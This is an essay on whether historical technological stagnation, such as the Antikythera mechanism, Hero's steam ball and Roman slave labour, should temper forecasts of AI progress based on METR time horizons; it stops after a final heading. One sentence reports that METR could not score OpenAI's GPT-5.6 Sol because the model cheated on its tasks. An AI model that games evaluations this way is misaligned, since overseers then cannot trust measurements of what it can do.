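# Historical technological stagnation as evidence about an AI plateau

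## Smooth AI forecasts and the argument from history

Technological stagnation is a long period in which a society or a field adds little to what it can do. Several premodern societies built sophisticated devices and then stopped improving them, stopped using them, or forgot how to make them. Some writers cite this history as a reason to doubt forecasts that artificial intelligence will keep improving at its recent pace.

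A smooth forecast is a prediction that AI capability will keep rising along its recent trend, without a long halt or a sharp jump. It would be wrong if progress reached a plateau, a period of years in which the best performance on some measure barely improves, or if progress accelerated as AI systems took over more of the research that produces their successors.

The best-known series of AI measurements begins with models from 2019, so it is too short to show how long technical progress usually lasts. People look for evidence in the history of other technologies, even ones as remote from data centres as ancient gearwork.

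### How forecasters extend the line

That series comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

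p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

To make the forecast, researchers plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time D, in days. If the horizon today is H, the forecast for d days from now is H × 2^(d/D).

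Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 7.1 in a year (2^(365/129)). The smooth forecast for February 2027 is roughly 85 hours, a little over two working weeks.

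The answer depends heavily on where the line begins. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it published doubling times for other periods, and the same arithmetic applies to them:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times | 85 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

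All three are reasonable readings of "the recent trend", and the last is almost five times the first. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from about 5 to 61 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and people have timed only a handful of those. The slope is more certain. ErnestScribbler's November re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

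A straight line on METR's chart does not quite show constant progress, because equal distances on the vertical axis can represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

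Still, people who extrapolated the trend have recently forecast too low. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, adjusted the long-run trend slightly upward to get a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later, with the Opus 4.6 estimate available and ten months left in the year, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

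METR found that an exponential fit the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is reasonable practice, but it leaves room for the historical objection, because growth processes often level off and even a careful fit to the rising part of a curve doesn't show where the top is.

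### Where AI stands in December 2026

The task suite METR was using this spring can't reliably measure the strongest models. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview measured at about 17 hours in April. In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert lists about 11 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, 71 if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 if they count as successes.

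METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress remains exponential on some work, chiefly where a computer can check the answer. Models lag on work that requires judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

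Computing power, better algorithms and data drive the improvement. More computing power lets developers train larger models and run more experiments, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. In coding and mathematics, developers can generate much of the training signal automatically, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All of this takes money, and rising revenue gives companies more to spend on computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026.

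The newest input is AI's own help with research. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

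Some forecasters no longer expect AI progress to follow a smooth trend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 an AI company will have systems good enough to replace all its human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what follows. More capable models add to total research effort, which yields still more capable models, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could weaken this loop. The doubling of the pace of progress so far is evidence against economists who expected the shortage to slow progress immediately, though it could still do so later.

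### Four meanings of stagnation

People use "stagnation" for at least four different conditions, and a case of one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest kind of plateau is slower improvement. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon stretched from 129 days to 258, commentators would write that AI had hit a wall, yet the time horizon would still grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

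A plateau requires the best performance of any model to level off for years. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had a horizon of under 6 hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a month earlier. This was not a plateau, because the 12-hour record still stood and was soon broken. A flat line on a chart can also mean that the test has no harder questions left.

A technique is in disuse when nobody practises it any longer but people could revive it from surviving knowledge. After the Space Shuttle retired, the United States still had the knowledge to build rockets, but it had no spacecraft of its own to carry astronauts to orbit and bought seats on Russian ones.

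Loss is a stronger condition, in which nobody alive can reproduce the technique without inventing it again. The Lycurgus cup, a fourth-century Roman glass vessel, looks green when lit from the front and red when lit from behind. Gold and silver particles about 50 to 70 nanometres across cause the effect, which researchers worked out only around 1990.

The kind of stagnation that matters most for AI forecasts is a plateau. A craft can stay in daily use for centuries without improving, and a society can lose one craft while improving a dozen others, so a list of forgotten techniques is not necessarily a list of plateaus.

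Slow adoption is also a separate matter, because a model may be able to do a job years before firms reorganise to let it. During those years, productivity figures could stay flat while capability climbed. Models' performance on real work, once people do use them, may also differ from their benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

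The gap is surprisingly large, and Naam adds that it has been widening. But the real-world horizon at OpenAI still grew between June and October, though more slowly than the forecasts implied. The comparison includes little from Anthropic, which has not published similar data. Naam has a good case that benchmark trends overstate practical ability, but showing that progress has halted would require different evidence.

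### The argument in three premises

With those distinctions in place, the historical case against smooth forecasts comes down to this:

1. Advanced technologies have often stalled.
2. They stalled for social causes that the trend itself did not reveal.
3. Causes of that kind could act on AI.

If the premises hold, a forecaster should be less confident in the extrapolated trend than its fit to past data suggests. Someone can accept this and still think continued progress is the most likely outcome.

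The word "often" in the first premise implies a rate, which can't be calculated from lists of lost technologies because they leave out the techniques that people kept and improved. Calculating a rate also requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply odds, and it is far from obvious that a bronze calendar and a language model belong in the same set.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The proposed causes of stagnation include slave labour that made machines not worth building, knowledge confined to a small elite, skills that passed through too few hands, and the collapse of the institutions that paid for the work. All of these lie outside the technology, so nobody would find them by studying its performance. METR's difficulty with S-curves is a statistical version of the same problem. Yet the premise is harder to establish than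 it looks, because no ancient counterpart of METR's chart exists. Historians reconstruct the "trend" in Greek gearing from a few objects and texts, and what looks like a steady rise or a sudden stop may only reflect which evidence survived.

The third premise is only about what could act on AI, and almost anything could. To change a forecast by a definite amount, a critic needs some idea of how likely each cause is to take effect in a given year, or a cruder substitute such as Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

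Unknown causes can speed up progress as well as slow it, so a forecaster who admits to not knowing what sustains the trend should widen the range of outcomes in both directions. Cotra's forecast for 2026, for example, was too low. The argument from history does not by itself justify widening only the lower end of the range. For that, the historical cases must resemble AI in the relevant respects.

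### Who has argued this way

None of the writers closest to this argument asserts all three premises and concludes that AI will stall.

Jonathan Blow, a video game designer, made the argument from history most bluntly in a talk at a developers' conference in Moscow in May 2019, transcribed in *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (Blow, 2021). Blow argues that "technology goes backward all the time", citing the Lycurgus cup, Byzantine flamethrowers, the geared Antikythera mechanism and the fall of the Bronze Age states. In Blow's account, each generation must pass on what it knows, but some knowledge is lost along the way, and complexity makes the losses worse. Blow then argues that software is already in decline and that faster hardware has hidden the decline.

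The evidence for a decline in software is thin, consisting largely of bugs that Blow ran into over a few days, with no comparable count from an earlier decade. The best modern example in the talk also weakens its thesis, because it suggests that an industry can lose knowledge and still advance. A chip architect recalled that Texas Instruments had shipped faulty parts because young engineers did not know what older engineers had known about electrical interference. This was a real failure to pass on knowledge, but it happened in the hardware industry, whose decades of progress Blow ranks among the greatest accomplishments in human history.

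Blow also makes an exception for machine learning, saying its algorithms "have legitimately gotten better", though they are a small part of all software and rely heavily on computing power. The talk therefore supports the first premise and offers one possible cause for the second, but on AI it comes close to a concession.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. In a video script that broadly summarises the chapter, A Happier World mentions two historical episodes, the slowing of science in the Islamic world from the twelfth century and the levelling off of Greek growth after about 300 BC. The main worry, however, is that research gets harder. By one estimate, each doubling of technological advancement takes four times as much research effort as the last. With a fixed number of researchers, if one doubling took 10 years,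 the next would take 40 and the one after that 160.

This mechanism differs from Blow's because it doesn't require anyone to forget anything. The script also reaches a different conclusion, presenting AI as a possible way out of stagnation in other fields, because machines could supply the research effort that a population that is levelling off cannot. The open question is whether research on AI gets harder faster than AI can add to the research workforce. Carl Benedikt Frey's *How Progress Ends* (2025) focuses instead on the institutions under which people invent.

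*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, is the most cautious treatment. It argues that informed people disagree deeply about whether AI will transform society because they hold different views of technological history. "Transformationalists" expect human-level AI to arrive and change everything. The strong version of this view holds that this is inevitable, the weak version only that it is probable. Weak "skeptics" offer rival curves, while strong skeptics deny that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long run.

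The camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible, over what span of time prediction makes sense, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini propose a simple model for the third question. Bottlenecks (B) accumulate as the world grows more complex, and innovations (I) break through them. If B grows faster than I, the result is stagnation; if they grow at the same rate, steady growth; if I grows faster, something like the "singularity" of runaway progress. The model can be used to classify opinions but not to test them, because nobody has a way to count bottlenecks or innovations.

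Their history of failed curves is more useful, because it includes both forecasts that assumed a ceiling and forecasts that assumed none. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a law of acceleration from coal output to human thought and expected "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, an advocate of S-curves, fitted one to internet adoption and predicted a ceiling of around 72%, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

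Fisher and Severini hold that believers in transformation carry the heavier burden of argument, but they do not predict a plateau. They also hold that answers to the three questions cannot be scientifically proved. The second claim is too strong, at least for the near term. In November 2026, Davidson and Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within days of METR's report on Anthropic because of evidence about how fast models were improving and why. People's views of history may well explain their starting positions, but measurements can still change their minds.

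## The Antikythera mechanism and the thin survival of geared instruments

The Antikythera mechanism, one of Blow's examples of technology going backward, is an ancient Greek astronomical calculator with bronze gears. No other surviving object from antiquity approaches its mechanical complexity, and historians know of nothing as complex until the great European clocks of the fourteenth century. Only a handful of geared instruments are known from the 1,400 years in between.

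### A calculator from a shipwreck

In spring 1900, sponge divers sheltering from a storm near Antikythera, a small island between Crete and the Greek mainland, found an ancient wreck loaded with bronze statues, glassware and jewellery. Freeth writes in *The Antikythera Mechanism* that they also brought up a green lump the size of a large dictionary. It split apart some months later and exposed gearwheels about as big as coins.

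The ship probably sank around 65 BC, when the device may have been new or already old. *The Antikythera Mechanism* (Moussas, 2011) gives a probable date for the device of 150 to 100 BC.

About a third of the Antikythera mechanism survives, in 82 fragments. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reports 30 surviving gears, 27 of them in the largest fragment. X-ray scans in 2005 let researchers trace the gearing at the back and read inscriptions that corrosion had hidden for two thousand years.

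A single input, probably a hand-knob, drove every pointer. The front showed the Sun and Moon moving through the zodiac. The back had two main dials. The upper was a calendar of 235 months, and the lower followed the Saros, a 223-month cycle after which eclipses repeat. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) describes symbols on the lower dial that gave the type and time of each expected eclipse. The inscriptions describe a display of the five planets then known, but almost all of its gearing is lost, so every reconstruction of it is conjecture.

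### How the gears encode a month

When one gearwheel drives another, the second wheel's speed is the first wheel's speed multiplied by the number of teeth on the first and divided by the number on the second. To make a pointer follow the Moon, a designer therefore needs a fraction that matches the Moon's motion and wheels whose tooth ratios multiply to that fraction.

Greek astronomers knew that 19 years contain almost exactly 235 months, counted from new moon to new moon. In those 19 years the Sun goes round the zodiac 19 times. The Moon overtakes the Sun 235 times, so it goes round 235 + 19 = 254 times. The Moon pointer must make 254/19 turns, or about 13.37, for each turn of the Sun pointer. Wright (2024), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, sets out the wheels that do this:

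64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 × 32/32 = 254/19

The last pair only reverses the direction, so that both pointers turn the same way. The 127-tooth wheel is hard to avoid because 254 is 2 × 127 and 127 is prime. The Moon speeds up and slows down along its orbit. To imitate this, the maker set two 50-tooth wheels on slightly different axes and coupled them with a pin on one that slides in a slot on the other. This varies the Moon pointer's speed without changing its average.

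The mechanism's gears could not reproduce some of the best astronomical rules available because those rules involved large prime numbers. Babylonian astronomers had an accurate rule for Venus, 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, and a wheel with 1,151 teeth would not fit in the case. The number 462 in the Venus inscription implies a substitute, 289 cycles in 462 years, which is nearly as accurate and uses numbers with only small prime factors.

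The mechanical design is much less impressive than the arithmetic. Wright, a former curator at London's Science Museum who has built working models of the device, points out that two driving pairs (128/38 × 127/32) would give the same 254/19 ratio as the mechanism's three, with less friction and slack. The gearing for the back dials uses six pairs of wheels where four would do.

Wright explains much of this by arguing that the instrument began with only the front dial, and that later mechanics added first the pin and slot and then the back dials. Two 38-tooth wheels turn at the same speed and do similar jobs but have quite different mountings, as if different people made them, and traces of wood suggest that the original case was smaller. Freeth and colleagues instead admire the ingenious sharing of gears and call the mechanism a creation of genius. The two views are compatible if a very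 good astronomer specified the ratios and ordinary craftsmen fitted them in.

### Whether it worked

The mechanism's gear teeth are simple triangles, unevenly spaced, which limited its accuracy. In *Before & After the Antikythera Mechanism*, Edmunds (2012) summarises an earlier simulation based on tooth positions in the X-ray scans. The calendar pointer would have been about 2 days out on average and the eclipse pointer about 5, accurate enough to pick the right month most of the time. The Moon pointer, which the gears speed up, could easily have been 20 degrees out at some point in the year. Edmunds, an astrophysicist at Cardiff University, suggests the device was more for display than accurate calculation.

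That simulation ignored the shape of the teeth, so it could not show whether the wheels would jam. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) used a program that models the outline of each wheel, including its teeth, turns the wheels against each other and detects where the outlines collide. With perfectly spaced triangular teeth, the errors were small, and the calendar and eclipse pointers were always off by less than a day.

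They then added two kinds of manufacturing error: random misplacement of individual teeth, and a systematic error caused partly by wheels turning slightly off-centre. They ran each of 15 gear pairs 200 times and accepted a failure rate of 1% per pair, which still gives the whole device a 14% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^15). To keep every pair within the 1% limit, teeth could be misplaced by no more than about 4% of the spacing between them, and the systematic error could not exceed a tenth of a degree.

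Most of the errors that Edmunds measured are larger. When Szigety and Arenas simulated the mechanism 30 times with the measured values, it jammed in 90% of the runs. The gears for the eclipse dial ran for 121 days of indicated time on average, those for the Moon 129 days and those for the calendar 234. Because one input drives all the gears, a single jam stops the whole machine, so the user could typically have advanced it by only about four months before it stopped.

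Either the mechanism never worked properly or the measurements overstate its original errors. Szigety and Arenas prefer the second explanation, and they are probably right. Seawater corroded the gears for two thousand years, many wheels are incomplete, and the scans may not resolve the tips of the teeth. In *An Antikythera Field Trip*, Sathishkumar (2026) adds that the lump cracked and shrank when it came out of the water, then deformed further as it lay untreated for two years. The simulation also scatters its errors at random, whereas a craftsman could turn each pair of gears by hand and file down any tooth that stuck. Wright deliberately made an early model somewhat crudely, because scholars of the time mistakenly believed the instrument could work only if it was extremely well finished.

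Their other argument, that nobody would build something so elaborate if it didn't work, is weaker. A rich owner might well have put up with a showpiece that often jammed and had to be freed.

A working version would still have been near the limit of its technology. With the largest errors that still let the wheels turn, the Moon pointer was typically off by about 9.5 degrees. The pin and slot, the most sophisticated part of the design, were meant to add a variation of only about 6.5 degrees, which is smaller than that error.

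### What came afterwards

Ancient writers called devices of this kind "spheres". Edmunds lists eleven passages that mention them, over some 600 years from Cicero in the first century BC to the poet Nonnus in the fifth century AD. Many refer only to the famous sphere of Archimedes, who died in 212 BC, but Edmunds counts at least four as independent. Cicero, for example, mentions one that the philosopher Posidonius had recently made.

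The ancient passages about models of the heavens rarely describe the mechanism inside. Price prints the main ones in translation in *On the Origin of Clockwork, Perpetual Motion Devices, and the Compass*. In Cicero's account, a Roman turned Archimedes' bronze sphere and the Moon fell behind the Sun by the right number of revolutions, which suggests gearing. Pappus, a later Greek mathematician, describes water-driven models, and the poet Claudian describes a glass sphere. Price doubted that the earliest spheres had gears. Edmunds thinks they probably did, since the Roman architect Vitruvius describes toothed drums in a water clock of the third century BC. The texts are good evidence that educated people knew of mechanical models of the heavens, but poor evidence of how many geared ones existed.

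The objects and designs that historians can examine are few:

| Device | Date | What survives | Gearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antikythera mechanism | Before about 65 BC | 82 fragments | 30 wheels, originally more |
| Byzantine sundial-calendar | About AD 500 | Four parts | A few wheels and a ratchet |
| Al-Biruni's calendar | About 1000 | A written design | 8 wheels |
| Isfahan astrolabe | 1221/2 | The complete instrument | 8 wheels |
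| French geared astrolabe | About 1300 | An incomplete instrument | Several wheels, with slightly rounded teeth |
| De Dondi's clock | 1364 | A full description | Dials for the Sun, Moon and planets |

The Byzantine device is a brass disc 13.5 centimetres across. According to the Science Museum's entry *Byzantine sundial-calendar*, the owner could use it to tell the time in 16 places, from Rome to Alexandria, and to predict the phase of the Moon and the positions of the Sun and Moon in the zodiac. *Portable Universal Sundial with Gearwork Calendrical Apparatus*, from an ISAW exhibition at New York University, lists the device's context as unknown, so nobody can connect it to a workshop or an owner.

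Al-Biruni, a Persian scholar, described a geared calendar in enough detail to check its arithmetic. A pinion turns once a week and drives a chain of wheels. The first large wheel, with 59 teeth against the pinion's 7, turns once in 59 days, or two lunar months of 29 and 30 days. Two more pairs of wheels slow the motion to give the year: 59 × 59/19 × 48/24 is about 366.4 days, so the calendar drifts by more than a day every year. The Antikythera mechanism, some eleven centuries older, uses a ratio of 254/19, which is off by only about two hours in 19 years.

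Muhammad ibn Abi Bakr, a craftsman in Isfahan, built a similar calendar into the back of an astrolabe, a flat instrument for finding the time and the positions of stars. The Museum of the History of Science's *Astrolabe gearing* (2005) identifies it as the oldest geared mechanism to survive complete. Its maker simplified al-Biruni's scheme so that only one wheel had an odd number of teeth, which made the other wheels easier to mark out.

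In Europe, complex gearing returned quickly. Richard of Wallingford, abbot of St Albans in England, built a planetary clock in about 1320, and in 1364 Giovanni de Dondi of Padua completed a clock more complicated than any other until comparatively modern times. Later clocks were mostly simpler because most buyers wanted to know the hour and didn't need planetary positions. But clockmaking was thriving, as clocks spread from cathedrals to houses and then to pockets, and makers added the spring drive and later the pendulum. A historian who had only de Dondi's clock and an ordinary wall clock from 1450 might conclude that the craft had collapsed.

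### One tradition or repeated invention

Price argued that geared instruments descended in a single line from the Greeks through the Islamic world to Europe. Al-Biruni's wheels have triangular teeth and sit on square shanks, exactly as in the Antikythera mechanism, and his calendar performs some of the same functions. After examining the fragments in Athens, Price thought the connection was even closer.

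The shape of the teeth is weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, because anyone cutting small wheels with simple hand tools will tend to produce triangles. Two unconnected workshops could easily arrive at the same form. About five centuries separate the Byzantine calendar from al-Biruni's text. People can also invent such machines independently. By Price's own account, the Chinese line of astronomical machines that led to Su Song's clock tower of 1090 developed largely without Western influence. An eleventh-century Andalusian engineer, al-Muradi, seems to have used gears with pins for teeth, though the drawings survive only in a later copy.

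The close match between their layouts is good evidence of a link between al-Biruni's design and the Isfahan astrolabe. A link between the Greek world and the Byzantine calendar is plausible, because Claudian and Nonnus were still writing about spheres within a century or so of the calendar's making. The only evidence for a link across the centuries between the Byzantine calendar and al-Biruni is the resemblance between the two designs. On balance, a continuous tradition of simple Sun-and-Moon gearing seems more likely than three separate inventions.

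Nothing comparable connects the mechanism's planetary displays to de Dondi's. Europeans learned to model the planets from the equatorium, an instrument that reproduced Ptolemy's geometry with movable parts, usually without gears. Its designs reached them from Islamic Spain. De Dondi in effect geared a set of equatoria together. The astronomy and the simple gearing had both survived, and fourteenth-century clockmakers combined them again.

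### Why the craft grew so little

The best-documented explanation is that these instruments were luxuries. The Antikythera ship was carrying expensive goods, probably to Rome. After the fall of Syracuse in 212 BC, the Roman general Marcellus took two of Archimedes' spheres, put one in a temple and kept the other in his family. In 1232 an Egyptian or Syrian sultan gave the emperor Frederick II a planetary machine worth more than 5,000 ducats, and Edward III of England rebuked Richard of Wallingford for spending so much on a clock. These cases suggest a small market, though they don't identify who paid for the Antikythera mechanism.

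The evidence for weak practical demand comes more from the mechanism's inaccuracy than from ancient testimony. A Moon pointer that strays by 20 degrees is little use to an astronomer. Edmunds considers whether the Romans might have wanted a geared calculator for their accounts and land surveys, but notes that irregular triangular teeth would have made one unreliable. Edmunds also mentions the alternative of cheap labour with an abacus, a version of the argument that slavery held back machines.

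By comparison, thousands of astrolabes survive in museums, which *Astronomical Methods and Instrumentation in the Islamic World* (2025) takes as a sign of extensive use. The paper describes how Islamic makers developed the astrolabe from Greek prototypes and used it to find prayer times and the direction of Mecca.

Medieval people melted down old brass, but evidently not so thoroughly that a popular instrument like the astrolabe vanished. If geared calendars had been nearly as common as astrolabes in the Islamic world, more than one complete example should survive. The comparison doesn't extend to ancient Greece, because these astrolabes are at least eight centuries younger than the mechanism and have had far fewer chances of being melted. Ancient bronze was probably scrapped, but no text records this happening to a sphere, and the loss of objects wouldn't explain the lack of improvements.

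Some texts were certainly lost, including a book by Archimedes on sphere-making that Pappus mentions. No original mechanical drawing survives from between about 300 BC and AD 400, and later copyists often did not understand what they were copying. It is unknown whether these losses held makers back, because they may have learned mostly through hands-on work.

There is little direct evidence that geared instruments had few makers. Richard of Wallingford told the king that nobody would be able to build such a clock after his death, but he was defending an expensive project, and de Dondi built something similar within decades. Edmunds also raises religious hostility as a possible cause, but based on only one passage, which blames "monstrous demons" for a mechanical model of the heavens. That is weak evidence for an explanation meant to cover a thousand years.

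The gear teeth may have mattered as much as any of these causes. If hand-cut triangular gears were already close to jamming, adding more of them would have increased friction and improved accuracy little. The limit would then have been partly technical, which would weaken the claim that such crafts stalled purely for social reasons.

### Counting from one survivor

Wright infers from the alterations that there was a "significant population of instruments" and a number of workshops to repair and modernise them. In this view, the mechanism is the only known example simply because the ship carrying it sank, divers recovered it and scholars recognised it. The alterations, if real, show that at least two people or workshops had the skill, but not that there was a significant population of instruments.

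Even the count of one instrument is slightly uncertain, because the fragment with the front dial has no surviving join to the others. Wright allows that it could come from a second instrument stowed nearby, though he provisionally treats them as one. Ancient Origins' *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer* cites a 2024 analysis by Woan and Bayley that found the fragment's calendar ring most likely had 354 or 355 holes, which fits a lunar year but does not fit easily with gearing designed around the solar year.

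The number of survivors depends on how many devices people made and on the chance that each would last. Ten devices with a one-in-ten chance of surviving would leave one on average, and so would a thousand devices with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Nobody knows the chance that ancient bronze gearing would survive, so the single survivor is consistent with either number.

Simple gearing for the Sun and Moon survived, or people reinvented it, but nothing as complex as the Antikythera mechanism appears in the surviving record for more than a millennium afterward. This gap can't establish when a plateau began or how long it lasted, because nobody knows what the best device of 200 BC or AD 200 could do.

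## Roman steam and water power: did slave labour hold back machines?

Slavery is the most familiar explanation for why the ancient world built so few machines. According to this argument, owners had plenty of cheap forced labour, so they had no reason to save any. The usual example is a steam-driven ball that Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer in Roman Egypt, described in the first century AD, more than 1,600 years before the first practical steam engine.

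The steam ball was nowhere near ready to be developed further, so it is not a clear case of a social cause such as slavery halting a technology. Water power is a better test, because Roman water-mills worked and archaeologists can study how widely people used them.

### Hero's steam-driven ball

Hero's device had a hollow metal ball that turned on pivots above a closed cauldron. When the water boiled, steam rose through a pipe into the ball and escaped through bent tubes on opposite sides. The jets pushed back against the tubes, much as a rocket's exhaust pushes the rocket, and spun the ball.

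*Engineering in the Ancient World* (Landels, 1978) describes a working model of Hero's steam ball that reached about 1,500 revolutions a minute, which may have been faster than anything else in Hero's world except a spinning top. But power is turning force multiplied by speed, so for a given power, a faster machine turns with less force. One man on a treadmill can keep up about a tenth of a horsepower. A ball producing the same power at 1,500 revolutions a minute would have a turning force of about half a newton-metre, roughly what a half-kilogram weight exerts at the end of a 10-centimetre arm. To grind grain with it, an owner would have had to gear it down heavily. Hero knew a suitable gear, though friction would have wasted some of the power.

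The worst problem was the joint where the steam pipe entered the ball. If the joint was loose, steam leaked and the pressure fell, and if it was tight, the ball wasted energy rubbing against the pipe. Landels had great difficulty finding a compromise. He thinks that, with the technology of Hero's day, the whole device might have turned as little as 1% of the fuel's heat into useful work.

At that efficiency, a fire would have to supply 26.8 million joules an hour to replace one man. Charcoal yields about 27.8 million joules per kilogram, so the machine would burn nearly a kilogram an hour, or close to ten in a working day. Somebody would also have to make and carry the charcoal, stoke the fire and refill the cauldron. Landels concludes that the machine would have cost far more to run than the man it replaced. It would also have cost more than a free man on ordinary wages, so slavery isn't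 needed to explain why the ball remained a toy.

The ball also lacked a piston, which the first useful steam engines had. Hero knew about pistons and cylinders from the force pump, and about valves from a fountain that worked like a modern garden sprayer. Landels argues that the essential parts of a crude steam engine existed but nobody combined them. He is right about the parts, but it is much easier to see which ones belong together once someone has built the engine.

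### The argument from cheap labour

Moses Finley, a historian of the ancient economy at Cambridge, made the best-known case that slavery held back ancient technology in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965). He drew on Alexis de Tocqueville's 1831 notebooks from the United States, in which a Louisville merchant complained that slavery deprived masters of energy and enterprise. Finley advised caution in comparing the American South with Greece and Rome but thought this particular comparison "valid and necessary". He also noted that ancient states coped with growing populations by sending people abroad to settle or by bringing in booty and tribute, and he took this as proof that they could not raise productivity by much.

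The economic part of the thesis is easy to write down. A machine pays for itself if it costs less per year than the labour it saves:

K × (r + 1/T) + m < n × w

Here K is the price of the machine, r is the interest rate, T is the number of years the machine lasts, and m is its yearly running cost. The machine replaces n workers, each of whom costs w per year.

Suppose a mill costs 1,000 coins, lasts ten years and needs 90 coins a year for repairs and attendance. At 6% interest, it costs 1,000 × (0.06 + 0.10) + 90 = 250 coins a year. It replaces two people who grind grain by hand. If each is a hired worker on 200 coins a year, the mill saves 400 and the owner gains 150. If each is a slave whose food and clothing cost 80 coins a year, the mill saves only 160, and the owner loses 90 by building it. (The figures are invented, but the break-even point of 125 coins per worker shows how the same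 mill can be a good investment in one society and a bad one in another.)

The 80 coins cover only a slave's yearly upkeep. Owners also had to buy their slaves, and the money they spent could have earned a return elsewhere. If a slave's purchase price is 600 coins and the slave works for 20 years, interest adds 36 coins a year and replacement adds 30, which brings the total to 146. Two slaves then cost 292 coins a year, so the mill saves money. The calculation is much the same for an owner who already has the slaves, because the mill would free them for sale or for other work.

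Slave labour can therefore delay a machine, but only when its full cost to the owner is low. This would have been most likely just after a successful war, when captives flooded the market. It could also happen in the slack months of the farming year, because an owner who has to feed a workforce through the winter anyway saves very little by giving its winter work to a machine.

The formula is harder to fill in with Roman figures. The emperor Diocletian's price edict of AD 301 set maximum prices of 2,000 denarii for the stones of a water-mill, 1,250 for those of a donkey-mill and 250 for those of a hand-mill. But Wilson (2002) points out in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy* that these prices leave out the building, the wheel and the channel that brought the water. The stones alone cost eight times as much as those of a hand-mill, so a poor household would have gone on grinding by hand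 whether or not it owned slaves.

The American South also fits the cost argument poorly. Its slaveholders quickly took up the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, after 1793. The gin greatly reduced the labour needed for that one task, which made slaves more profitable, and planters responded by growing more cotton with more slaves.

### The argument from attitudes

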